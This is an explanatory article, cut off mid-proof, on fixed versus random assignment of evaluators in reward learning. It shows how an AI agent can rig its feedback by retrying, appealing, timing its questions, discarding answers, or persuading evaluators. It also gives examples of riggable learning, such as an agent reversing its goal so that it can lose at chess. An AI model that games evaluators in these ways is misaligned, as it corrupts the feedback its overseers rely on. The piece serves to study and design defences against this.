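# Fixed and Random Assignment of Evaluators: What They Guarantee and How Resampling Undoes Them

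## Why it matters who answers an agent's question

Evaluator assignment is the rule that determines which person, or which AI model standing in for a person, answers an AI system's question about what people want. Under fixed assignment, the system's operator names the evaluator before the system acts, and that choice does not change. Under random assignment, a random process that the system cannot affect picks the evaluator from a known pool. Courts assign cases to judges in much the same ways. Both rules prevent the party with an interest in the outcome from choosing who answers, but either can fail if that party can ask again and get another answer.

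### How an agent learns from answers

In this setting, an agent is a system that asks questions and gains more from some answers than from others. An evaluator is the person or model that answers a question or scores a piece of work. The learner is the process that turns evaluators' answers into an estimate of what people want, and it may be part of the agent.

The best-known arrangement of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the loop in statistical terms. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. From many such picks the learner fits a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a number. The usual assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring answer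 A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two equally good answers each win half the time, and an answer that scores one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. The learner finds the scoring function r that makes the recorded picks most probable. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high values of r, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A limited number of human choices therefore influences everything the model later writes.

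The formula has no term for the annotator, so it treats all the picks as if one person had made them. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) object in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three of the most influential RLHF studies assumed this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Good reasons to choose among evaluators

An operator has good reason to consider whom to ask, because answers cost money and some evaluators know more or are less tired than others. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a system selects the questions whose answers it will learn most from. For these reasons, such systems have begun to select who answers as well.

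Freedman and her co-authors built a test case around a program that recommends conferences to a doctoral student but is not told which kinds of paper are relevant to the student. At each step, the program either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor answers at random, one does slightly better than chance, and the third is almost always right. Over 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of each, a program that picked its professor earned more than one that was assigned a professor at random, which typically failed to find the best conference. The most reliable professor was not always the best one to ask, because a less reliable judge's error rate gives some idea of how much better one item is than another, which the program can't learn from an expert who always prefers the better item.

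The operator can also choose who answers. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) studied how to assign warranty claims to technicians, who sort them into categories to train a classifier. Their method assigns each claim to one technician before anyone has labelled it, based on the technicians' known accuracy and how many claims each can handle. It minimizes the worst expected error, so the harder claims go to the more accurate technicians. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) chose annotators by mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy, and got fewer labelling errors. However, she simulated the annotators and assumed that mood and fatigue affect accuracy, so her result estimates what an operator could gain if that assumption holds for real workers.

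### When the agent gains from a particular answer

All of these systems choose an evaluator for the quality of the answer. The danger comes when an agent chooses one for its content.

Letting the program choose which professor to ask is harmless in the conference example for two reasons. First, the professors agree on what is relevant and differ only in how reliably they report it. Second, the program is rewarded for the true relevance of what it recommends, whatever the professors tell it, so a convenient but wrong answer would only lead it to worse recommendations. Freedman and colleagues state the first condition explicitly and set aside conflicts of values as a separate problem.

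Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give an example in which both conditions fail. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. A child who wants to be a banker can get a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can get only 1, because success as a banker is easier to achieve. If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals what they think. But if the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it does best by asking the mother, so its choice of parent determines its career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning roughly that its expected result depends on how the agent behaves. They attribute this problem to agents learning their goal while pursuing it, since the agent can then optimise the answer as well.

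An agent can exploit this only if it can predict how each evaluator will answer, and there is evidence that it often could. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators and asked language models to predict how each annotator would judge new cases. Models that had seen a few of the person's earlier judgments were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than models that had not. That advantage is modest on any one question, but an agent that asks thousands of questions can use it on each one.

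An agent can learn to seek out generous evaluators without intending to. If asking a generous evaluator led to a high score, training that reinforces whatever led to high scores will reinforce asking that evaluator. Standard RLHF is partly protected because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the model in training can't choose who judges it. The risk grows as developers build agents that decide when to consult someone and whom to consult.

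### A simple model of a score

The effect is easiest to see where an evaluator gives a piece of work a number. That number has three parts:

score = true value + leniency + occasion noise

The true value is a property of the work. Leniency is an evaluator's constant tendency to score above or below the pool's average, and it averages zero over the pool. Occasion noise is the variation in one evaluator's answers to the same question at different times, and it averages zero for each evaluator.

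Suppose an answer has a true value of 70 out of 100, and the pool consists of Ada, who scores 6 points high, Ben, who scores at the average, and Carla, who scores 6 points low. Each adds 4 points on a good day and subtracts 4 on a bad day, and both kinds of day are equally common.

| Evaluator | Leniency | Score on a good day | Score on a bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +6 | 80 | 72 | 76 |
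| Ben | 0 | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Carla | −6 | 68 | 60 | 64 |

The expected value of a score is the average of all possible scores, each weighted by its probability. If the evaluator and the day are both chosen at random, the expected value is 70, the average of the six scores in the table, though none of those scores is 70. Bias is the expected value minus the true value. It is 6 points for Ada, −6 for Carla, and zero for the random draw. Variance measures scatter as the average squared distance between a score and its expected value. Ada's scores always fall 4 points from her own average, so her variance is 16. The variance of the random draw is 40, of which 16 comes from good and bad days and 24 from the differences between the three people.

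Bias and variance need different remedies. Averaging a hundred of Ada's scores removes nearly all the scatter, but the average will be very close to 76, which is still 6 points too high.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these components for twelve AI judges, which each scored the same 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Real differences between essays on the same prompt accounted for 56.7% of the variance in scores, constant differences between judges for 16.7%, and variation when the same judge rescored an essay for 7.8%. As with Ada, repetition made a judge's score steadier but not more accurate.

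How lenient human raters are depends a good deal on who they are and how they were trained. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries for OpenAI. Most raters were close to the average, but three were consistently lenient and three others tended to be severe. But in a second set of essays that Sunkavalli used, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by only about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. An agent facing a well-trained human panel would therefore gain little by picking a lenient rater.

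The agent may still gain from occasion noise, which is substantial even in people who have no stake in the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and did so again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in two large feedback datasets, where the typical annotator routinely gave inconsistent scores for similar prompts. AI judges are inconsistent too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. That figure is probably high for ordinary use, because the pairs were closely matched and the order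 of the two responses varied between trials.

The model does not account for a generally severe judge who scores a particular essay generously. In Sunkavalli's data, such interactions between judge and essay made up a further 14.3% of the variance, nearly as much as constant leniency. An agent that can match evaluators to questions therefore has more to gain than the model implies. The model also sets average leniency to zero by convention. Sunkavalli's twelve judges averaged about 88 points below the human scores, and choosing among them at random would have reproduced that shortfall on average. "True value" here means the average value the whole pool would give, and no assignment rule corrects an error that the whole pool shares.

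### Assignment rules and the ways around them

Under free choice, the agent picks the evaluator when it asks. If it wants a high score, it picks Ada and can expect 76. A fixed assignment to Ada also gives 76, but the operator could just as well have named Carla, and then the agent would expect 64 and could do nothing to raise it to 76. With one random draw, the expected score is 70 regardless of what the agent wants, though any single score may be quite inaccurate.

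The remaining case is random assignment with redraws. A redraw is any event that gives the agent another evaluator, or another answer, for the same question. An agent that draws Carla can now try for Ada, and if it keeps the better score its expected result rises above 70, further with each extra draw. It can get a redraw by four routes:

- **Retry:** the agent asks the same question again, of a new evaluator or of the same one on another day.
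- **Appeal:** the agent contests an answer it dislikes, and a further evaluator decides.
- **Choice of timing:** the agent holds its question back until a favourable evaluator is on duty or the assigned one is likely to be generous.
- **Discarding of answers:** the agent collects several answers and passes on to the learner only those that suit it.

Sending a repeated question back to the same evaluator only partly prevents this. Ada's leniency stays the same, but her scores still vary, so the agent can ask again and replace her 72 with an 80. The agent can also exploit this noise by choosing when to ask, if the noise follows a pattern it can observe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that change human judgments and warns that annotators' labels drift over time.

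An operator cannot simply forbid all four, because each has an honest use. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, and recommends repetition for that reason. Appeals correct mistakes, and a tired evaluator may do better the next day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments, for reasons such as incomplete responses and failed attention checks. These practices don't favour either answer as long as someone fixes the number of repeats beforehand and counts them all, or discards answers for reasons unrelated to which side they took, but an agent with a stake in the result has a reason to break both rules.

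When an operator commits to an evaluator, either by naming one or by drawing one at random, the commitment is meant to keep the agent from controlling the answer. The open questions are how much the operator gains from this, and how much of that gain remains when the agent can retry, appeal, choose when to ask, or discard answers it doesn't like.

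## What a committed assignment guarantees

### Why a random draw is unbiased

The guarantee behind random assignment comes from survey statistics, which estimates facts about a population from a sample of its members. Here the population is the pool of evaluators, and the quantity to estimate is the pool's average judgement on a question. The property that matters is unbiasedness, which Neyman (1934) defined in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. An estimate is unbiased if its mean over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates.

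Suppose the pool has N evaluators. Evaluator i's answer averages a_i over good and bad days, so the pool's average judgement is μ = (a_1 + … + a_N) / N. A chance device picks one evaluator, choosing evaluator i with probability p_i. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The chance of drawing an evaluator does not depend on how that evaluator will answer. The expected answer is therefore each evaluator's average answer times the chance of drawing that evaluator, added up over the pool: p_1·a_1 + … + p_N·a_N.
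2. If every evaluator has the same chance, each p_i is 1/N and the sum equals μ. The answer as given is an unbiased estimate.
3. If the chances differ, the learner divides the answer it receives by N·p_i. The expected result is the sum of p_i·a_i / (N·p_i). The p_i cancel, and the sum again equals μ.

The general form of step 3, named after Horvitz and Thompson (1952, *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*), also covers drawing several evaluators at once. If evaluator i has probability π_i of being in the sample, the learner divides each sampled answer by N·π_i and adds up the results. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) points out that this is the average of the sampled answers when all the probabilities are equal.

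In a pool of three evaluators, Ada, Ben and Carla give the same piece of work average scores of 76, 70 and 64. If Ada works twice as many hours as each of the others, the device might pick her half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The expected score is then 71.5, which is 1.5 points above the pool's average of 70. Dividing Ada's scores by 1.5 and the others' by 0.75 brings the expected value back to 70.

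The proof depends on two conditions. Step 1 requires that the draw not depend on the answer, so it fails if an agent looks at an answer and then decides whether to draw again. Step 3 requires every probability to be known and greater than zero. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) states the second condition for surveys: the estimate is unbiased if every member of the population has some chance of selection. If Carla never works evenings, an evening question can only reach Ada or Ben, and no weighting of their answers will reveal what Carla would have said.

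The proof doesn't require the evaluators' judgements to follow any particular pattern. Neyman wanted this robustness because the alternative, choosing a sample by hand to resemble the population, relies on the sampler knowing which resemblances matter. Brewer (2014) recounts Neyman's main example in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had picked 29 of the 214 districts in the 1921 census so that their averages almost exactly matched Italy's on seven variables. Neyman showed that the sample differed substantially from the country on other important variables. An operator who hand-picks a balanced panel of evaluators runs the same risk, because the panel may match the pool in age and training but still be more lenient.

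An unbiased method can still produce absurd estimates. In the weighted example above, a score of 64 from Carla becomes an estimate of 85. The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated the problem with a story, reproduced in *The Circus Example*, about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing one. His statistician's plan selects Sambo, a typical elephant, with probability 99/100 and gives each of the others a tiny chance. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If big Jumbo is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Every possible estimate is absurd, even though the average over all possible draws equals the herd's true weight.

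Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, describes how to reduce the scatter in such estimates by predicting every answer and applying the weights only to the prediction errors. If the learner predicts 70 from each evaluator before the draw, its estimate averages 74 when the device picks Ada, 70 when it picks Ben and 62 when it picks Carla. The expected value is still 70, with much less scatter. Rao adds that survey statisticians do not insist on exact unbiasedness, because it often makes the total error larger than necessary.

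A rival school of statisticians would drop the selection probabilities and rely on a model of the population. In Brewer's assessment, the model gives the better estimate if it is exactly right, especially in small samples, but with enough data the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is better unless the model is exactly right. The draw has a further advantage when an agent has a stake in the answer, because someone has to choose the model, and the agent may be the one choosing it if the learner is part of the agent.

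### Error over many questions

An operator usually needs answers to many questions, so how often the device draws matters as well as whether it draws fairly. Suppose the learner averages m scores to estimate the average true value of m pieces of work. Let V be the variance of leniency across the pool and W the variance of occasion noise. The estimate's mean squared error, the average squared distance between it and the truth, equals its squared bias plus its variance.

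If one named evaluator scores everything, the average score is the average true value, plus that evaluator's leniency L, plus the average of m noise terms. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of the noise terms has variance mW. Dividing that sum by m divides its variance by m², so the average noise has variance W/m. Adding questions therefore reduces the noise but doesn't change L.

Drawing one evaluator at random for all m questions makes L random, with mean zero and variance V. The estimate is unbiased over the draw, but every score contains the same L, so more questions do not reduce its effect. With a fresh draw for each question, each score has its own leniency term, and these terms average out as the noise does. A full panel, in which all N evaluators score every piece, removes leniency completely because it sums to zero over the pool.

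| Assignment rule | Bias | Mean squared error | Value if V = W = 1 and m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named evaluator with leniency L | L | L² + W/m | L² + 0.01 |
| One random evaluator for all questions | 0 | V + W/m | 1.01 |
| A fresh random evaluator for each question | 0 | (V + W)/m | 0.02 |
| All N evaluators on every question | 0 | W/(Nm) | 0.01/N |

A single random draw is no more accurate, on average, than choosing an evaluator without knowing how lenient each one is, since the average of L² over the pool is V. But it does prevent the agent and the operator from choosing the direction of the error. Drawing a new evaluator for each of a hundred answers also prevents this, and it reduces the mean squared error without requiring more answers. In the pool of Ada, Ben and Carla, where V is 24 and W is 16, the error falls from 24.16 to 0.40.

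Census takers had the same problem with interviewers. Rao recounts that in work from the 1950s, interviewer error dominated the total error when there were few interviewers, and a study of the 1950 US census confirmed that it was large for small areas. This is partly why the Census Bureau let people fill in their own forms by mail in 1960. In India, Mahalanobis had already found a way to measure the error by dividing a sample into random parts and giving each to a different interviewer. Differences between the parts beyond what chance explains then come from the interviewers. An operator can estimate evaluators' leniency the same way, but only if the assignment really is random.

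Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for the cases between one evaluator and the full panel. If K evaluators, drawn without repetition from a pool of N, all score everything, leniency contributes

V/K × (N − K)/(N − 1)

to the mean squared error. With a pool of five, one evaluator contributes V, two contribute 0.375V, and all five contribute nothing.

They tested this with five language models that took two benchmarks and also judged all the results. When one judge scored one answer to each question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score, so adding questions would hardly have reduced it. On MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, they allowed five judgements per question and compared ways of assigning them. The top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first on the full data in 51% of trials when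 one judge did all the scoring, 33% when a judge was drawn at random for each judgement, and 27% when all five judges scored the same answer.

Rotation, in which the judges take turns in a fixed order, gave the best result, 20%. Each judge scores equally many answers, so leniency cancels as it does with a full panel, and the mean squared error falls to W/m, or 0.01 in the example above, without extra judgements. But rotation is predictable, so an agent that decides when to ask could count the turns and wait for Ada's. The models that Zhu and colleagues test cannot do this because they don't control the order of the questions, which is shuffled beforehand so that it cannot line up with the judges' order.

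### Comparing two options

Fresh draws are the right choice for estimating how good an option is, but when comparing two options, the same evaluator should score both. Ada adds 6 points to each option, so her leniency cancels when the learner subtracts one score from the other. Only the two noise terms remain, with a combined variance of 2W. If a separate random evaluator scores each option, the difference also includes two unrelated leniency terms, which raise its variance to 2V + 2W. When V and W are both 1, the variance is 4 instead of 2.

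An operator making many comparisons can combine the two methods by drawing a new evaluator at random for each pair and having that person score both options. This prevents the agent from controlling the assignment, and the evaluator's leniency still cancels within each pair.

When competing systems get different judges, their scores can partly reflect the judges' leniency. *GIM* (2026), a test of broad reasoning, found that its AI judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits (a unit of log-odds), or about a third of the full range of ability among the models tested. It explains that a researcher who rescores a model with another judge cannot tell a stronger model from a more lenient judge unless the judges' leniency is already known. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, found that judges favoured systems from their own vendor. Excluding them from judging those systems gave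 each system a different set of judges, so the ranking partly reflected which judges had been excluded. Both projects solved the problem by estimating each judge's leniency and subtracting it, which works only for judges they had already measured.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared two ways of organising teams of AI agents on 43 products. The same judges scored both versions of each product, so that each judge's leniency would cancel out of the difference between the two scores. The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, mainly because some were more generous than others. Their judgements of the difference between versions were positively correlated, but the average correlation was only 0.29, so even with leniency removed they disagreed a good deal about which version was better.

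Cancellation also requires an evaluator to be equally lenient towards both options. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four AI judges compare 12 systems with a fixed competitor, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That advantage varied by system, up to 25 points, so it does not cancel when systems are compared. Zhu and colleagues also found favouritism. On their second benchmark, which simulates mental health support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 0.41 points above the panel's average on a five-point scale, and scored every other model below the panel's average. If an evaluator has a stake in one of the options, using that evaluator for both removes none of the bias.

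### When the learner's goal depends on the agent

The results so far concern the accuracy of a number. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when the answers become the agent's goal, and their definitions are a stricter test of an assignment rule. They apply the definitions to the child who adopts whatever career a parent recommends, with a reward of 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor.

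A reward function expresses a goal as numbers, assigning a value to everything the agent might do and see. A history is the record of what the agent has done and seen. An environment is a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did, including what each parent would say. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it begins with a probability for each. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history h and gives a probability to each reward function R.

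A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule that gives the right reward function, or probabilities for it, in each environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can choose what to find out, but its choices don't change which environment it is in.

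Being unriggable is a weaker property. After any history, the learner can average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability. A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of this average is the same whatever the agent does next. The average is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

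Which property the child's learning process has depends on what the child believes about its parents:

- **The parents always agree**, with equal chances that both say "banker" or both say "doctor". Asking either one reveals which world the child lives in, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- **Each parent is equally likely to say either**, independently of the other. Whomever the child asks, there is a 50% chance of each career. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it.
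- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor"**, and the child knows it. The child in effect chooses its own goal, so the process is riggable.

With independent parents, the child can influence its goal without any expected gain. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banker the child's goal with certainty, so a fixed rule would have to assign "banker" to this world. Asking the father would require the rule to assign "doctor". No fixed rule can assign both, so the process is not uninfluenceable. The child's choice of parent decides its career in this world, even though the child cannot tell in advance which choice leads to which career.

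Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent cannot shift its expected beliefs about a fact by choosing how to investigate it. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour.

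The converse offers limited reassurance because it can construct strange reward functions. For the independent parents, the constructed goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward in the world where both say "banker", and half of each reward in the world where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent considers these two worlds equally likely, and the average of the two goals is exactly the banker reward. The child therefore behaves as if it were learning a fact about the world, though nobody wanted that fact to determine its goal.

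Armstrong and colleagues' chess example shows how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it does this, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goals and then loses every game.

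A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career the child ends up with. A child that knows what she will answer will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It accepts a penalty that is a loss under both of its possible goals in order to secure the convenient one. An agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does this. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce this behaviour under some relabelling of its reward functions.

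One remedy is to make the goal depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead the one that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, because its own note is no evidence about what that person would have written. To apply the remedy, the designer picks a default policy, works out the history it would produce in each environment, and uses the reward function that the original process would have learned from that history. The result depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable. When the default policy is "ask the mother", the child's goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the child asks her.

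### Which assignment rules pass

That default is a fixed assignment. The following table applies Armstrong and colleagues' definitions to assignment rules, which their paper does not classify. In the table, each evaluator's answer counts as a fact about the environment.

| Rule | Can the agent change whose answer counts? | Can it change the expected goal? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator names an evaluator, whose answer counts whatever the agent does | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
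| An outside coin picks the evaluator, whose answer counts whatever the agent does | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
| The agent may swap exchangeable evaluators before seeing any answer | Yes | No | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The agent may redraw after seeing an answer | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

For a named evaluator, the fixed rule that the definition requires is "the goal is what Ada would say". Choosing the evaluator by coin flip also satisfies the definition. How the coin will land is part of the environment, so the rule is "the goal is what the evaluator picked by the coin would say". The agent may not know the goal for a long time, but its actions cannot change the goal.

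Two evaluators are exchangeable if swapping their names would not change the agent's predictions. An agent that can choose between exchangeable evaluators, such as the independent parents, gains nothing in expectation, but it can still choose for some other reason. In the simulations of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, even though the mother's answer was correct. A swap can also reverse the outcome if the same coin toss picks the evaluator and decides the agent's task, as in the chess example.

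Exchangeability is also fragile because it depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the child learns that its mother used to work in a bank and has a 90% chance of recommending banking, while the father is still equally likely to recommend either career. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 on average, compared with 5.5 for asking him. The process has become riggable even though its rules have not changed. Since language models can learn to predict individual annotators, as He and colleagues found, an operator should not count on evaluators remaining exchangeable for long.

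The same reasoning applies to when the agent asks a question. Ada on Monday and Ada on Friday are in effect two evaluators. If the agent cannot tell on which day she will be more generous, choosing between them is like swapping the independent parents. But if it knows that she is more generous on Fridays, the process is riggable even though the operator named her in advance.

An assignment is riggable if the evaluator can be redrawn after an answer, even if the evaluators are exchangeable. Suppose the child prefers "banker" and may ask the second parent after hearing the first parent's answer, and the last answer counts. If the first parent says "doctor", stopping makes that the goal, while asking again gives a 50% chance of "banker". The expected goal then depends on what the child does, so the assignment doesn't meet the definition of unriggable. The option to ask again raises the overall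 chance of "banker" from 50% to 75%, and more redraws raise it further.

Making every answer count does not fully fix this if the child still decides when to stop. Suppose the child's goal is the average of the answers it has collected, and it asks the second parent only if the first doesn't say "banker". The banker reward then has an expected weight of 62.5% in its goal, because the child averages in a second answer only when it dislikes the first.

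Even without redraws, a committed assignment can fail if the agent may decline to ask. Suppose the child knows that both parents would say "doctor." If it must ask, its choice of parent makes no difference. But if it can ask nobody and keep half its goal on each career, it can become a banker and count half of 10, or 5, while asking would leave it with a goal worth only 1. It therefore does better by not asking, and naming the mother in advance would not prevent this.

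An agent can skip asking the evaluator without harm only if the goal it has by default matches the answer it expects. This is true for the independent parents, since the child expects equal chances of each career and remains evenly divided if it asks nobody. An operator cannot rely on that match, because the agent's expectations change as it learns. The first two rules in the table therefore require the evaluator's answer to count whatever the agent does, so an agent that doesn't ask must still act on its best guess about what the evaluator would have said.

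Such rules are harder to use in practice because designers must settle a great deal in advance, since, as Armstrong and colleagues warn, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would also need to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent precisely enough for a machine to apply.

### What commitment never covered

The classification treats an evaluator's answer as a fact that the agent can discover but not change, which is wrong if the agent can persuade the evaluator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies people whose values change over time, and defines influence by comparison with an agent that does nothing. It counts a person's values as uninfluenceable if they would develop in the same way whatever the agent did. An agent has an incentive to influence someone towards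 particular values if those values are the most likely result whenever it acts optimally, but not when it does nothing.

A named evaluator can be more exposed to persuasion than a randomly drawn one, because the agent knows in advance whom to persuade. A child who must ask its mother, for example, has good reason to spend the preceding week telling her how enjoyable banking is. The counterfactual construction would exclude this influence by using the answer she would have given without it, but then someone has to estimate an answer she never gave.

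An assignment rule also doesn't determine which questions the agent asks. Suppose that half of an agent's reports deserve a score of 80 and half deserve 60. If it submits only the better ones, the average score will be about 80 instead of the true 70, even if each score is an unbiased estimate for its own report. The Horvitz–Thompson method applies here too, with questions in place of evaluators. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses it when selecting cases to label, so that a learner can favour informative cases and still estimate the overall average without bias. The method again requires every question to have a known chance of selection above zero, but a report that the agent never submits has no chance of being selected.

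Finally, the unbiasedness proof concerns the pool's average judgement, which may itself be wrong. Researchers often use panels of different AI judges, hoping that their errors will cancel. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared such judges with human voters and found that the judges tended to disagree with the humans on the same pairs of responses. A majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. The paper also cites a study of twelve AI judges. When all twelve chose the same response, so that any draw from the pool would have given the same verdict, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

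## How repeated draws turn random assignment into selection

A random draw keeps the agent from choosing its evaluator. If the agent may draw again and keep the answer it prefers, it can select among the evaluators' answers even though each evaluator is still drawn at random. How much it gains depends on the number of draws and how much the answers vary.

### The chance of at least one approval

Suppose that a randomly drawn evaluator approves a piece of work with probability p, and that each draw is independent of the others. One evaluator rejects the work with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so n evaluators all reject it with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one approves:

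P(at least one approval) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Draws | p = 0.30 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Work that 70% of evaluators would reject passes 97% of the time if the agent can draw ten evaluators and needs only one approval, even though the evaluators' standards haven't changed. If p is the share of evaluators who would approve the work, an agent that keeps drawing until one approves needs 1/p draws on average, which is 3.3 when p is 0.3 and 20 when p is 0.05.

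The draws are not independent if the pool is small and the device never picks the same person twice. In a pool of ten, three of whom would approve, five draws without repeats find an approver 92% of the time, compared with 83% if repeats are allowed. Eight draws without repeats always find one. Sending every retry to someone new therefore helps the agent, though it may look like a safeguard, because no draws go to people who have already refused.

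Retries help less when evaluators agree. Suppose that 60% of evaluators would approve half of the agent's work, and that nobody would approve the other half. The first draw still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but ten draws succeed only 50% of the time, because retries never get the other half approved. To predict the effect of retries, an operator therefore needs to know both the approval rate and how much evaluators disagree about the same piece of work.

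### Keeping the highest score

With numerical scores, the agent keeps the highest. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The highest of n independent scores is at most x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)^n.

For scores that follow a normal distribution, it is convenient to measure in standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Write m_n for the expected value of the highest of n scores. If φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance of a score of at most x, then

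m_n = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Cook (2026) uses this integral in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* to find the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is 2m_n because the normal distribution is symmetric. The value for 100 draws below is half of Cook's figure, and the others come from a University of Washington table.

| Draws | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
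|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first few draws bring most of the gain. Going from one draw to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than one.

The gain in points is m_n times the standard deviation of the scores. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives this product as the average overestimate when several evaluators score one item and differ only in their noise. The highest score is then the one with the largest upward error. Among ten evaluators, one who made no errors would give the highest score only if the other nine all scored too low, which happens once in 512 times.

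Ada, Ben and Carla's scores for the piece of work with a true value of 70 have a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The normal formula gives an average of 73.6 for the higher of two random draws, and calculating it directly from the six possible scores gives the same figure. For the highest of ten draws, the formula gives 79.7, but the true average is 79.0 because no score is above 80.

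Other pools fit the normal formula less well. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares the formula with the worst case. If the draws are independent and all follow the same distribution, the expected highest score is at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution's shape. This bound is 0.58 for two draws, barely more than the normal value, but 2.06 for ten and 7.0 for a hundred. The worst distributions have many scores slightly below the mean and a few far above it, roughly like a strict pool with one very generous member. An operator with such a pool should not assume that later draws will add little.

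Retries also distort competition. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Without ties, the rate is exactly n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest and n of them belong to the side with retries. An agent with ten tries therefore beats an equally good rival with one try 91% of the time.

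### A limit on how far selection can go

Free choice can turn an answer that only one evaluator in a thousand would give into a certainty. A limited number of random draws can't. Let A be any set of outcomes, such as all scores above 95, and let q be the chance that one draw lands in A. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can report an outcome in A only if at least one of its draws lands in A.
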